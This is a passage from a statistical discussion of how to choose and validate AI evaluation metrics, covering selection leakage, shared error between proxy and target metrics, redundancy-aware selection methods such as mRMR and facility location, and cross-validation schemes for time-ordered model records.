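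Cawley and Talbot also measured how much having too many choices hurts performance. They compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version has one setting for its sensitivity to all the inputs together, and the flexible version has a separate setting for each input. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so its best possible settings are at least as good. But it did worse on most of the datasets and significantly better on only one.

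On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training cases and 13 inputs, for example, the flexible version had an error of 22.8% on new cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. Yet the flexible version scored better on the tuning criterion, 37.0 against 42.6 (lower is better), because its extra settings had let the search fit the peculiarities of the sample.

Choosing among AI metrics carries the same risk, since each additional candidate is another chance to fit the peculiarities of 12 models. Cawley and Talbot expect the problem to be worst when there is little data and many things to tune. Their remedies include reducing the number of options and averaging several good ones instead of keeping only the best. An evaluator could drop metrics that have no plausible link to the target before looking at any correlations, or average the top few.

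### The measured size of selection leakage

In machine learning, leakage is any flow of information from the test data into building or choosing a model. Selection leakage is the use of test results to make that choice. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured selection leakage and several other kinds on 2,047 tabular datasets, each with two classes. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

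Choosing the best of ten configurations by their test results raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average, compared with picking one at random and validating it properly. It inflated the AUC on 92% of the datasets. Rescaling the data before splitting it, the mistake textbooks warn about most, had almost no effect. This suggests that standardising each benchmark's scores using all the models adds little bias, but choosing a benchmark using all of them can add a lot.

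Some of the 0.040 reflects real differences, because the best of ten configurations is often better than a random one. To separate real differences from noise, Roth looked at the effect of training the same classifier with ten random seeds and reporting the best run, assuming that seeds differ only by luck. By this estimate, noise made up about 90% of the inflation at the typical size of 1,900 cases. At 10,000 cases, the total inflation was about the same, but noise made up only about 10% of it.

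The effect of picking the best seed also depends heavily on sample size, falling from 0.137 at 50 cases to 0.059 at 2,000 and 0.005 at 10,000. Its size at ordinary sample sizes is less certain. One of Roth's experiments gives an average of 0.045 for the best of ten seeds, while another gives 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, whose result does not depend on the seed. An evaluator with 12 models is well below the smallest sample size tested.

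Roth also found that picking the best algorithm from a pool added 0.013, whether the pool had one, five or eleven algorithms. Roth's explanation is that the algorithms' errors are so correlated that extra candidates hardly raise the maximum, as in the calculation with 20 metrics. This is plausible, and the lack of growth with pool size supports it. But the 0.013 itself must come from some other difference between the two procedures, because a pool of one involves no choice.

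Roth's experiment on choosing input variables before splitting the data is perhaps the closest match to choosing a benchmark. Choosing them before the split added only 0.001 across 72 typical datasets, but it added 0.018 across 49 datasets with more than one variable for every ten cases, and up to 0.10 where there were about as many variables as cases. An evaluator with 20 metrics as variables and 12 models as cases has more variables than cases.

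The usual error bars also understate the uncertainty. Researchers often take the spread of errors across folds, divide it by the square root of the number of folds, and report a 95% interval. In Roth's tests, these intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time, because the folds share most of their fitting data and are not independent. Without the division, coverage rose to about 87%.

All these results come from ordinary tables of mostly unrelated cases. The effect sizes won't transfer to tables of AI models, but there is no obvious reason for selection leakage to be milder with a dozen related cases. If a developer uses a misalignment test to choose among models, the chosen model's result on that test is too optimistic for the same reason.

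### A noisy target

So far the target has been free of error, which is unrealistic. METR's maintainers, for instance, judged patches for only 95 issues, and another 95 would have given somewhat different merge rates. The reliability of a target is the share of its measured variance that reflects real differences between cases. If its errors are unrelated to the metric's, and the metric itself is free of error, then

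observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

If the target measurement has a reliability of 0.5, true correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 appear as 0.57 and 0.42. The order stays the same, but the gap on Fisher's scale shrinks from 0.41 to 0.19. Separating the two metrics as clearly as before would take between four and five times as many models. It may be easier to measure the target better on the models the evaluator already has.

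Choosing a metric is harder when the metric and the target have errors in common. Most of the work on this problem comes from online experiments, where companies face a similar choice. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of customers and compares them with another random group. It wants to know the change's effect on a slow, important outcome, such as long-term revenue, which the industry calls the north star. That effect is hard to measure in a few weeks, so the company uses a faster proxy, such as how much people browse. It picks a metric whose effects moved with the north star's in past experiments. Each experiment corresponds to a model in AI evaluation.

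The company estimates both effects on the same customers. If the treated group happens to contain more heavy shoppers, browsing and revenue both look better there, even if the change did nothing. Writing x and y for the true effects on the proxy and the north star, and eₓ and e_y for the errors in estimating them, the observed covariance across experiments is

Cov(x + eₓ, y + e_y) = Cov(x, y) + Cov(eₓ, e_y).

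The company wants to know the first term on the right but observes only the sum of both terms. A proxy and a north star metric would appear to move together even across experiments where no change had any effect.

### The case for subtracting the shared error

*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that running more experiments doesn't reduce this bias. The error term is the covariance between the two metrics among individual customers, multiplied by 4/n for an experiment with n customers split evenly. It shrinks when each experiment has more customers, but adding experiments of the same size only gives a more precise estimate of the covariance of the true treatment effects plus this error.

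The natural remedy is to estimate the error term from the customer data and subtract it. Bibaut and colleagues also describe a version that avoids introducing the error. It multiplies each customer's contribution by the average for the other customers in the same experiment, so no customer's random variation is multiplied by itself.

Subtracting the error covariance from the observed covariance can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a site's clicks and sales are positively correlated across customers, because active people do more of both, but clickbait changes raise clicks and lower sales. If the error covariance is 1 and the true-effect covariance is −0.5, the observed covariance is 0.5. Without the subtraction, the company would adopt clicks as a proxy for sales, even though the true effects on the two tend to move in opposite directions.

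Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, separate effects from errors with a hierarchical model. It assumes that every experiment's true effects come from one common distribution and that the measured effects add noise of known size, and it estimates the distribution from the whole record. They applied it to 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They also define the quality of a proxy for a new experiment as

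quality = corr(x, y) / √(1 + noise variance / true-effect variance),

where both variances are the proxy's. The formula rewards a proxy for tracking the north star and penalises it for being noisy.

The best proxy can therefore change with the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.9 and three times as much noise variance as effect variance, while proxy B has a true correlation of 0.6 and only 0.2 times as much noise variance as effect variance. Their qualities are 0.45 and 0.55, so B is better. With ten times as many customers, the noise variance falls to a tenth and the qualities become 0.79 and 0.59, so A is better. The same should apply to benchmarks. A benchmark with 50 very realistic tasks can be a worse indicator than a less realistic one with 1,000 tasks, but a better one if someone runs it many times.

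Sometimes the company can also measure the north star, but only very imprecisely. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives a weighted average of the two metrics for this case. With the baseline values from his simulation, and each metric in its own units, the formula gives the proxy about 93% of the weight when each group has 1,000 people and about 11% when each has 20,000. METR's merge rates are also direct but imprecise, because they come from few cases, so an evaluator could combine them with a pass rate instead of discarding one.

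### When subtraction makes the ranking worse

Subtracting gives a better estimate of how closely each proxy tracks the north star. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, asks whether it also gives a better ranking of proxies, and finds that it can give a worse one. Here is the two-candidate example from that paper:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-effect covariance | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
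| Shared-error covariance | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A is the better proxy, and it ranks first on average by both the observed and the corrected covariances. But the observed covariance is estimated from a limited number of experiments, so it has sampling error. Subtracting the shared error cuts A's lead from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing that sampling error. If the lead has a standard error of 0.4, the uncorrected ranking is right about 98% of the time and the corrected one about 69%. The corrected ranking would need 16 times as many experiments to be right as often as the uncorrected one.

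The example works because the better proxy also has the larger shared error. There is some reason to expect this, since metrics that are more closely correlated across customers have larger shared error and may also respond similarly to changes. The clickbait example assumes the opposite, so the assumption needs to be checked against data.

Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, examined this with 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies, using short-term profit as the north star. To measure true agreement without any subtraction, he randomly split each experiment's customers into halves and compared a proxy's effect in one half with the north star's effect in the other. The errors are independent because the halves share no customers. Across candidates, the rank correlation between this measure and the size of the shared error (itself expressed as a correlation) was 0.65.

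That figure is uncertain because 55 of the 69 candidates are combinations of the same 14 metrics. For those 14 alone, the correlation was 0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.90. For all 69, the correlation was 0.34 on the covariance scale used in the two-candidate example.

Provenzano then built a simulation from the measured properties of the experiments, so that the correct ranking was known, and gave every method the exact size of the shared error. He also ran the simulation with the shared error set to zero, and tested the methods on real experiments that had played no part in the ranking:

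| Treatment of the shared error | Pairs in the right order, simulated | Same, with no shared error | Score on held-out real experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, with the proxy's own noise corrected | 85.4% | 80.7% | 0.286 |
| Kept, with no correction | 81.7% | 60.2% | 0.249 |
| Partly removed | 78.8% | 80.7% | 0.213 |
| Removed | 73.0% | 71.5% | 0.211 |
| Removed, then rescaled | 64.3% | 63.2% | 0.124 |

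The score in the last column is the rank correlation between a method's ratings of the candidates and the profit from using each candidate to make decisions. Rankings got worse as the methods removed more of the shared error. When the simulation had no shared error, the uncorrected method lost its lead, as expected if the shared error had been helping it. The method in the first row did best in both simulations, but the uncorrected method was better at finding the top five candidates, recovering 67% of them against 52%.

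Another method in the study illustrates Cawley and Talbot's point about bias and variance. Its estimates of the true correlation were too high by only 0.006 on average, while the uncorrected estimates were too low by 0.187. The uncorrected method could still order more pairs correctly, 82% compared with 72%, because a bias that all candidates share does not affect their order.

The real experiments support this pattern weakly. The order of the methods closely matches the simulation's, but none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant on its own. All the data come from one platform, and a few experiments had such large effects that, for the typical candidate, the 262 experiments counted as only about ten.

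The held-out test also showed that ignoring shared error in the final check can inflate a method's score. When Provenzano made each decision and measured its payoff on the same customers, the uncorrected method's score rose from 0.249 to 0.562. The final check therefore has to be free of shared error, whether or not the evaluator corrects for it when choosing a proxy.

### When each side is right

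The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Someone estimating how strongly a proxy tracks the target, for example to predict how far the target will move, should remove the shared error because leaving it in makes that estimate wrong. Someone who only needs to order the candidates should remove it if there is a lot of data, the target is reliable, or the shared error is not positively related to the candidates' quality.

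How well simple subtraction works depends heavily on the reliability of the target. In Provenzano's data, reliability was about 0.10, meaning that only a tenth of the measured variation in profit effects was real. At that reliability, subtraction still ranked worse than no correction with 1,000 experiments, the most he simulated. It was ahead of no correction with 262 experiments at a reliability of 0.60, and with 50 at 0.95. He reconstructed the simulation that Bibaut and colleagues had used to test their methods and found a reliability between 0.976 and 0.999, so it is not surprising that subtraction worked well there.

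The exact point where the balance tips is uncertain even for Provenzano's own data. A simplified formula in his paper puts it at about 605 experiments if one measures the link between shared error and proxy quality with correlations, and about 151 with covariances. The actual number of experiments, 262, lies between the two.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The decomposition also holds for AI models, with models in place of experiments and tasks in place of customers. The metric and the target share error when they come from the same runs on the same tasks. METR's pass rates and merge rates are an example, since a model that got lucky on some issues would do better on both. In A/B tests, each experiment has its own customers, but if all models attempt the same issues, an easy set raises all their scores together. Any correlation from shared error then comes only from luck specific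 to individual models.

An evaluator can easily copy the splitting method by computing the pass rate on half of the issues and the merge rate on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. Halving 95 issues makes both measurements noisier, but there is no shared sampling error to subtract. There is also none to subtract if the target comes from different tasks, as it would when a benchmark stands in for performance at someone's job.

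The numbers carry over less well. Provenzano had millions of customers per experiment, so he could estimate the shared error almost exactly. An evaluator with 95 issues can't, and subtracting a rough estimate would add noise of its own. There are also far fewer cases. Provenzano's formula for the effective number of experiments is

(Σd²)² / Σd⁴,

where d is each case's distance from the average. Applied to the five models with scores on Terminal-Bench Science, it gives 3.3. With so few cases, a full correction is unlikely to improve a ranking. But whether the shared error helps the ranking, as it did for Provenzano, is unknown for AI benchmarks, because his evidence comes only from the behaviour of shoppers.

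The hierarchical model's assumption that experiments are independent draws from one distribution transfers worst of all to AI evaluation. Tripuraneni and colleagues, who make this assumption, call it strong and say it does not suit every application, though they found no significant evidence against it in their own company's A/B tests. Successive generations of AI models fit it much less well than those tests do.

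AI evaluation also has a shared error that none of these methods addresses. If the same AI grader scores both the metric and the target, and it gives higher scores to a certain style of answer, models with that style will do well on both. Adding more tasks doesn't reduce this error, and splitting the tasks in half doesn't remove it, because the same grader scores each half. To remove it, the evaluator has to use a different grader, human or AI, for the target.

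## Picking a small set of metrics that do not repeat one another

An evaluator who picks several metrics by taking the top few from the validation ranking will tend to get versions of the same test, because whatever makes one metric track the target usually makes closely related metrics track it too.

Suppose metric A has a correlation of 0.90 with the target, B has 0.88 and C has 0.50. A correlates at 0.85 with B but at only 0.20 with C. The share of the target's variance that two metrics explain together is

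R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the target and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. A alone explains 81%. Adding B raises this to 86%, while adding C raises it to 92%, even though C on its own explains only 25%.

The same thing happens with real scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) used the results of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test, to choose a few subjects that predict the others. One baseline picks the subjects with the highest average correlation with the rest and ignores overlap among its picks. A single subject chosen this way explained 86.0% of the variance in the other subjects' scores on held-out models, compared with 75.1% for a random subject. Ten subjects chosen this way explained 88.6%, less than the 91.1% explained by ten random subjects.

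### Minimum redundancy, maximum relevance

The minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance algorithm (mRMR) scores each candidate by how much it has to do with the target, less how much it has to do with the metrics already chosen. It usually measures both by mutual information,

I(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a quantity is. Mutual information is zero when X and Y are independent, and unlike correlation it also registers curved relationships. For two normally distributed variables with correlation r, it equals −½ ln(1 − r²).

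Searching every possible set takes too long when there are many candidates, so the algorithm is greedy:

1. Choose the metric with the highest mutual information with the target Y.
2. Score every remaining metric Xᵢ against the set S of metrics chosen so far, using one of the two formulas below.
3. Add the metric with the highest score, and repeat until the set is large enough.

difference score = I(Xᵢ, Y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

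quotient score = I(Xᵢ, Y) / [(1/|S|) Σ I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)]

Both sums run over the metrics Xⱼ in S, and |S| is the number of metrics in it.

For the three metrics above, it is simplest to use the correlations themselves as the measure of relevance and overlap. A has the highest relevance, 0.90, so it goes first. The scores for second place are then:

| Candidate | Relevance | Overlap with A | Difference | Quotient |
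|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.50 |

C ranks first on both scores. Converting the correlations to mutual information gives the same order, though the difference scores are then close, at 0.12 for C and 0.10 for B.

Both formulas have weaknesses. The quotient can favour a metric with almost no relevance. For example, a relevance of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.01 give a quotient of 5, twice C's. Averaging the overlap can also let near-duplicates into the set. If the set already holds A and four metrics that each overlap B by 0.20, B's average overlap is only 0.33 and its difference score is 0.55, so it would beat another candidate with C's numbers. Penalising the largest overlap instead of the average would prevent this.

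A more basic difficulty is that the overlaps are estimates, sometimes based on very few models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos matched each benchmark in their table with the one it correlated with most, and found a median correlation of 0.97. Some of these matches make little sense. GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web search, but only five models, all frontier models, have scores on both. An algorithm that penalises redundancy would discard one of these tests because of those five data points.

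### Lasso and ridge regression

Lasso and ridge regression approach the problem through the weights in a prediction formula. Both fit the target as a weighted sum of metrics, and both add a penalty on the size of the weights w:

ridge: minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ wᵢ²

lasso: minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

Here y is the measured target, ŷ the prediction and λ the strength of the penalty. The lasso selects metrics by setting many weights to exactly zero, which drops those metrics from the prediction, while ridge shrinks the weights but normally keeps every metric.

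Ridge and the lasso differ most when metrics are nearly identical. If two metrics are exact copies, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. For a total weight of 1, the ridge penalty is 1² + 0² = 1 if one copy gets all the weight and ½² + ½² = ½ if both get equal weight, so ridge splits the weight equally. The lasso penalty is 1 in either case and doesn't favour one division over another, so with near-copies the division depends on small chance variations in the sample.

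Suppose two metrics correlate at 0.95, and across twelve past models the first has a correlation of 0.80 with the target and the second 0.76. The lasso then gives the second metric a weight of zero, however small λ is. If the two correlations with the target were swapped, it would drop the first metric instead. Even if both true correlations are 0.80, the measured ones will differ by 0.04 or more in about half of all samples of twelve models. Ridge, with λ set to half the number of models, gives the metrics weights of 0.35 and 0.28. Swapping the correlations swaps these weights but hardly changes the predictions.

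Ridge is therefore steadier, but it saves no money because the evaluator still has to run every metric. A sensible combination is to choose the metrics by another method and then weight them with ridge.

### How well mRMR works on benchmark questions

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested this combination on a smaller version of the problem. They chose a few questions from a benchmark so that a model's answers to them would predict its score on the whole benchmark. Each question corresponds to a metric, and the full benchmark score is the target.

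In one comparison they used seven benchmarks, chose 10% of the questions with the help of 30 models, and predicted the scores of other models. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) and the share of model pairs that each method put in the wrong order, which follows from the rank correlation they report:

| Method | Error, in points | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| mRMR with kernel ridge | 1.93 | 8.2% |
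| Best of 10,000 random sets, with kernel ridge | 2.31 | 10.0% |
| Clustering on estimated question difficulty | 2.35 | 10.2% |
| Average of random questions | 3.54 | 11.5% |
| Clustering on models' answers | 4.88 | 12.8% |

Kernel ridge is a version of ridge regression that also uses products of pairs of scores. The top two rows use the same prediction method, so the gap between them reflects the choice of questions. That choice seems to provide most of the benefit for ranking models, because a plain average over the questions selected by mRMR ranked them about as well as the regression did.

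Bowyer and colleagues also measured how often each method chose the same questions when the source models changed. On their scale, 1 means an identical set every time and 0 means no more agreement than random choice. mRMR was the most stable of the competitive methods. It concentrates on questions of medium difficulty, whereas the clustering methods select questions to represent the whole benchmark. Choosing by relevance alone tended to predict worse, and the lasso's picks overlapped heavily despite its reputation for removing duplicates.

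With very few source models, estimates of mutual information are poor, and clustering on estimated difficulty had lower errors than mRMR. On summarisation tests with continuous scores, mRMR did not consistently beat trying thousands of random sets. It still outperformed the other methods when the researchers left out a whole family of models, but not when the new models were stronger than the old ones.

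Choosing among whole benchmarks is harder than this task, where the target is the average of the questions being chosen from. Every question contributes to that average, and a lucky answer raises both the metric and the target. With an outside target, such as maintainers' decisions on patches, a benchmark's relevance is uncertain, and a dozen models is fewer than the number at which mRMR began to struggle.

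### Coverage

mRMR needs a target. Often the evaluator has no measurements of one and just wants a few benchmarks that stand in for the whole suite. Coverage objectives suit this case because they score a set S by how well it predicts every benchmark j. Smola compares two of them:

explained variance = Σⱼ R²(j | S)

facility location = Σⱼ maxᵢ max(rᵢⱼ, 0), with i in S

R²(j | S) is the share of benchmark j's variance that a regression on all the chosen benchmarks explains. Facility location instead uses only j's highest correlation with any one chosen benchmark. The name comes from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one.

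Neither formula penalises similarity among the chosen benchmarks. Selecting for coverage still tends to avoid duplicates, because a duplicate usually adds little, but there are exceptions. In the earlier example with A, B and C, suppose the suite has 30 other benchmarks that each correlate at 0.83 with both A and B, and that C adds no information about them once A is in the set. A alone explains 69% of the variance of each of the 30. A and B together explain 74.5%, because averaging two noisy measurements of the same ability cancels some of the noise. Adding B therefore contributes 30 × 0.056 = 1.68 for the other benchmarks and 0.28 for B itself, while adding C contributes only 0.96, all of it for C itself. Selecting for explained variance would choose B, the near-duplicate that was rejected under mRMR.

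Facility location would choose C here because it does not reward averaging. It chooses a near-duplicate only when that benchmark better represents a sizeable group. An improvement of 0.05 on each of 30 benchmarks would be enough.

The opposite mistake is to choose benchmarks only because they differ from one another. Maximising the entropy of the chosen scores can lead to this, because it keeps adding whichever benchmark the current set predicts worst. That benchmark may be an outlier that doesn't help predict any of the others.

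Smola tested these objectives on 11 tables of public scores, repeatedly choosing benchmarks on about nine tenths of the models and predicting the remaining scores of the other tenth. These are the shares of variance explained with five benchmarks on his four main tables, where zero means no better than guessing the average and negative values mean worse:

| Table | Facility location | Explained variance | Entropy | Highest average correlation | Random |
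|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.687 | 0.744 |
| Nine merged leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.481 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress (earlier version) | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.300 | 0.032 | 0.120 |

Facility location was significantly better than random choice in 16 of the 32 combinations of table and set size, and never significantly worse. Explained variance significantly beat facility location in six, but by at most 0.005. Several tables share data, so the 32 tests are not independent.

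Facility location's advantage over random choice also shrinks quickly as more benchmarks are selected. On the text-embedding tasks, it led by 0.157 with one benchmark and by only 0.023, no longer a significant difference, with five. Accounting for length can matter more than the choice of objective. When the selection was limited to 1% of MMLU's questions, the subjects chosen by facility location explained 83.6% of the variance if the method took each subject's length into account and 37.3% if it did not, compared with 70.7% for randomly chosen subjects.

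The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to frontier models. It uses an earlier version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection, with 83 models, 49 benchmarks and two thirds of the scores missing. No method was significantly better than random choice at any set size. The set chosen for explained variance would have explained 75.6% of the variance if the estimated correlations had been exact, but on held-out models it did worse than guessing the average. The data were too sparse to estimate the correlations reliably, and a better selection objective can't correct for that.

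Small differences between selection methods can be misleading, as an earlier version of Smola's paper shows. It recommended choosing benchmarks by the mutual information between the chosen and unchosen scores (not with a target, as in mRMR), because this had beaten entropy for small sets. That result depended on a tie broken by rounding error, and the current version withdraws the recommendation.

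### BenchPress's five benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used BenchPress, the tool that predicts missing scores from two factors, to choose a small set of benchmarks. They started with none and kept adding the one that most reduced the prediction error over the whole table. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). Given only a model's scores on these five, BenchPress predicted its scorecard with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which replaced Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1 with Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, had an error of 4.55 points.

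The greedy search seems to have missed little. Trying all 142,506 sets of five from the 30 most promising benchmarks gave the same five. An exhaustive search of the cheap candidates lowered the error only from 4.55 to 4.47.

As Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge, the 3.93 figure includes selection optimism because they selected the five benchmarks on the same table on which they measured the error. It therefore does not estimate how well these five would work on other models. When Smola chose benchmarks on the earlier, smaller table without using the models he was going to predict, his methods had no significant advantage over random choice. He also used a different prediction method, so his result does not show that BenchPress's five are no better than random, but it gives reason to doubt the clear lead over random sets in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own test.

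The scoring also makes the result look slightly better than it is, because it counts the visible scores as predictions with zero error. These make up at most 420 of the table's 2,604 scores, or 16%. If they made up the full 16%, the reported median would be roughly the 40th percentile of the errors on the scores BenchPress had to predict.

The best five also depend on the purpose. When the researchers optimised for ranking models correctly instead of predicting their scores, the search returned GPQA Diamond, BrowseComp, Codeforces, DROP and ScreenSpot-Pro. Only two of these are in the original set. The researchers advise repeating the search for every new version of the table.

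Some of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's longer lists contain closely related tests, such as two years of the AIME mathematics contest. They explain that including both averages out noise when no other good test of the ability is available, much like the choice of B above. Smola notes that, for a linear predictor like his, their rule becomes adding the metric that most increases explained variance at each step.

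### What the dropped metrics would have shown

Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running. It can reveal contamination, meaning that a model saw the test questions during training. The usual sign is a score well above what similar tests would suggest, so an evaluator needs those tests for comparison. If a model has memorised last year's mathematics contest, it will score lower on a new contest of the same difficulty. An evaluator who dropped the new contest as redundant would miss the contamination and carry the inflated score into every prediction based on it. Smola found that selecting benchmarks with coverage objectives never placed one with simulated contamination among the first five, but this doesn't help if a benchmark becomes contaminated after the evaluator has chosen it.

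New failures are also easy to miss. A predicted score estimates what a model with these few results would score if it resembled past models. If a new training method damages one skill but doesn't affect scores on the chosen benchmarks, the prediction for that skill will look normal. When Smola removed a whole group of benchmarks before selecting the set, the chosen set predicted that group no better than a random set did.

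The hardest loss to notice is a dimension on which older models hardly differed. Suppose one test measures an ability a, and another measures a + b, where b is a separate ability unrelated to a. The correlation between the tests is

r = 1 / √(1 + v),

where v is the variance of b across models divided by the variance of a. If older models are nearly equal in b, so that v is 0.02, the correlation is 0.99 and any sensible method will drop one of the tests. If models in the next generation differ as much in b as in a, the true correlation falls to 0.71. An evaluator who kept only the test of a can't see the differences in b, and can't see that the correlation has fallen either, because computing it takes scores on both tests. Smola suggests periodic full evaluations to keep developers from tuning their models to a narrow set of benchmarks, and these would also give the evaluator a chance to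 discover b.

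## Cross-validation for data ordered in time

An evaluator can estimate how badly a set of metrics chosen on old models might fail on the next generation by choosing metrics using only the models that existed at some past date, then checking them on the models that came later. But each such test leaves out part of an already small record. Statisticians have devised several compromises between respecting the order of the data and using as much of it as possible.

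### Ways to split a dated record

Suppose an evaluator has twelve past models with known targets, numbered 1 to 12 by release date. Here is one example fold from each common scheme:

| Scheme | Fits on | Tests on |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled four-fold | The other nine | 2, 7, 9 |
| Contiguous four-fold | 1–3, 7–12 | 4–6 |
| Last-block holdout | 1–9 | 10–12 |
| Expanding walk-forward | 1–8 | 9 |
| Rolling walk-forward | 3–8 | 9 |
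| hv-block | 1–3, 9–12 | 5–7 |
| Purged four-fold with embargo | 1, 2, 9–12 | 4–6 |

Shuffled k-fold, the ordinary version, assigns models to folds at random. Contiguous (or "blocked") k-fold cuts the record into k consecutive stretches and tests on each in turn. Both test every model once and use later models to predict earlier ones.

Last-block holdout splits the data once and tests on the newest models. Walk-forward validation repeatedly moves the split forward, fitting on models 1 to 6 to predict model 7, then on 1 to 7 to predict model 8, and so on. The rolling version drops the oldest model whenever it adds a new one, so in this example it always fits on six. Repeated holdout uses several randomly chosen dividing dates, fitting on a window before each date and testing on a window after it.

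The last two schemes in the table leave gaps between the fitting data and the test data. In hv-block cross-validation, the test block has 2v + 1 consecutive cases, the evaluator discards h cases on each side, and the block slides forward one case at a time. In the table, v and h are both 1. Purged k-fold starts from contiguous folds and discards fitting cases whose targets overlap in time with the test block's targets. An embargo is a further gap that keeps the fitting data and the test data from carrying information about each other. The table assumes that purging removes one model on each side of the test block and the embargo removes one more after it.

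Karpman, Basu and Easley (2022), in *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data*, used purged folds to test whether one firm's trades help predict another firm's volatility. They divided the sample into six intervals and removed five days of data on each side of the test interval. Their inputs cover about four trading days before each date and their targets about four days after it, so cases up to eight days apart can share some trades. Removing five days therefore excludes the cases that overlap most but leaves some that can still share trades.

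### Why no scheme has everything

Ideally, every fold would fit on nearly the whole record, the tests would cover nearly the whole record, and no fold would use later cases to predict earlier ones. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that these aims conflict. The proof uses three quantities:

- α is the share of the record that the smallest fitting set contains.
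- β is the share of the record that all the test sets cover together.
- Λ is the largest share of the record that any fold fits on from after one of its own test cases.

Every scheme satisfies

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ.

The proof is a counting argument. In a record of T cases, let p be the position of the earliest case that any fold tests. The p − 1 cases before it are never tested, so p − 1 is at most (1 − β)T. The fold that tests p fits on at least αT cases, of which at most p − 1 come before p. At least αT − (1 − β)T must therefore come after it, and dividing by T gives Λ ≥ α + β − 1. The result holds for any data and any prediction rule.

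For the twelve models, the values are:

| Scheme | α | β | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-block holdout | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Walk-forward from six models | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Four-fold, shuffled or contiguous | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| hv-block | 0.58 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Purged four-fold with embargo | 0.50 | 1 | 0.58 |

Of the twelve models, walk-forward fits on six in its smallest fold, tests the other six and never fits on models later than those it tests. The share fitted plus the share tested can be at most 1 plus the share of later models used in fitting, and walk-forward reaches that limit, with 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 + 0. Contiguous four-fold always fits on nine models and tests all twelve. When it tests models 1 to 3, all nine fitting models are later ones, so it also reaches the limit, with 0.75 + 1 = 1 + 0.75. For walk-forward to test nine models instead of six, it has to start with only three.

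The α of 0.5 makes expanding walk-forward look worse than it is, because only its first fold has a fitting set that small. On average, it fits on 8.5 of the twelve models, or 71%, compared with 50% for the rolling version. Besides making the estimated error too high, small fitting sets favour simple rules because, as Li points out, complex rules usually gain more from extra data. Walk-forward might therefore select a single metric over a combination of five that would have done better with all twelve models.

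### Leakage depends on distance

The harm from using later data depends less on how much of it a fold uses than on how close it is to the test cases. Let δ be the distance from a test case to the nearest later fitting case. If the loss always lies between −M and M, Li shows that later data can shift the expected loss on that case by at most

2M · D(δ),

where D(δ) measures how strongly the record up to one date depends on the record from δ steps later. Formally, it is the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs from what it would be if the two stretches were independent. D is zero for independent data. If it shrinks by a factor of e every τ steps, a gap of 3τ reduces it to about 5% of its starting value. Li recommends a gap as long as the target takes to resolve, plus two or three times τ.

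Li demonstrates the effect on 3,000 days of simulated returns that are random and independent. The target for each day is the sum of the next 20 returns, which nothing can predict. The inputs are four running averages of past returns. To predict a day's target, the rule finds the day in the fitting data with the most similar averages and copies its target. Because the averages change slowly, that day is often the one just before or after the day being predicted. The two targets then share 19 of their 20 returns, which makes the rule look skilful.

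These are the correlations between predictions and targets, where the right answer is zero:

| Scheme | Correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled five-fold | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous five-fold | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Purged five-fold | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Walk-forward with a gap | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last-block holdout with a gap | 0.044 | 0.028 |

Shuffled and contiguous five-fold have the same α, β and Λ, but in the contiguous version only days near a boundary between blocks, about 5% of the record, have targets that overlap with those of fitting days. The walk-forward and holdout figures are both compatible with zero. The holdout has the largest standard error because it tests on the fewest days.

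Li also varied the gap, the number of days removed on each side of the test day. The false correlation was 0.340 with no gap, 0.071 with four days, 0.023 with eight, and practically zero with 14.

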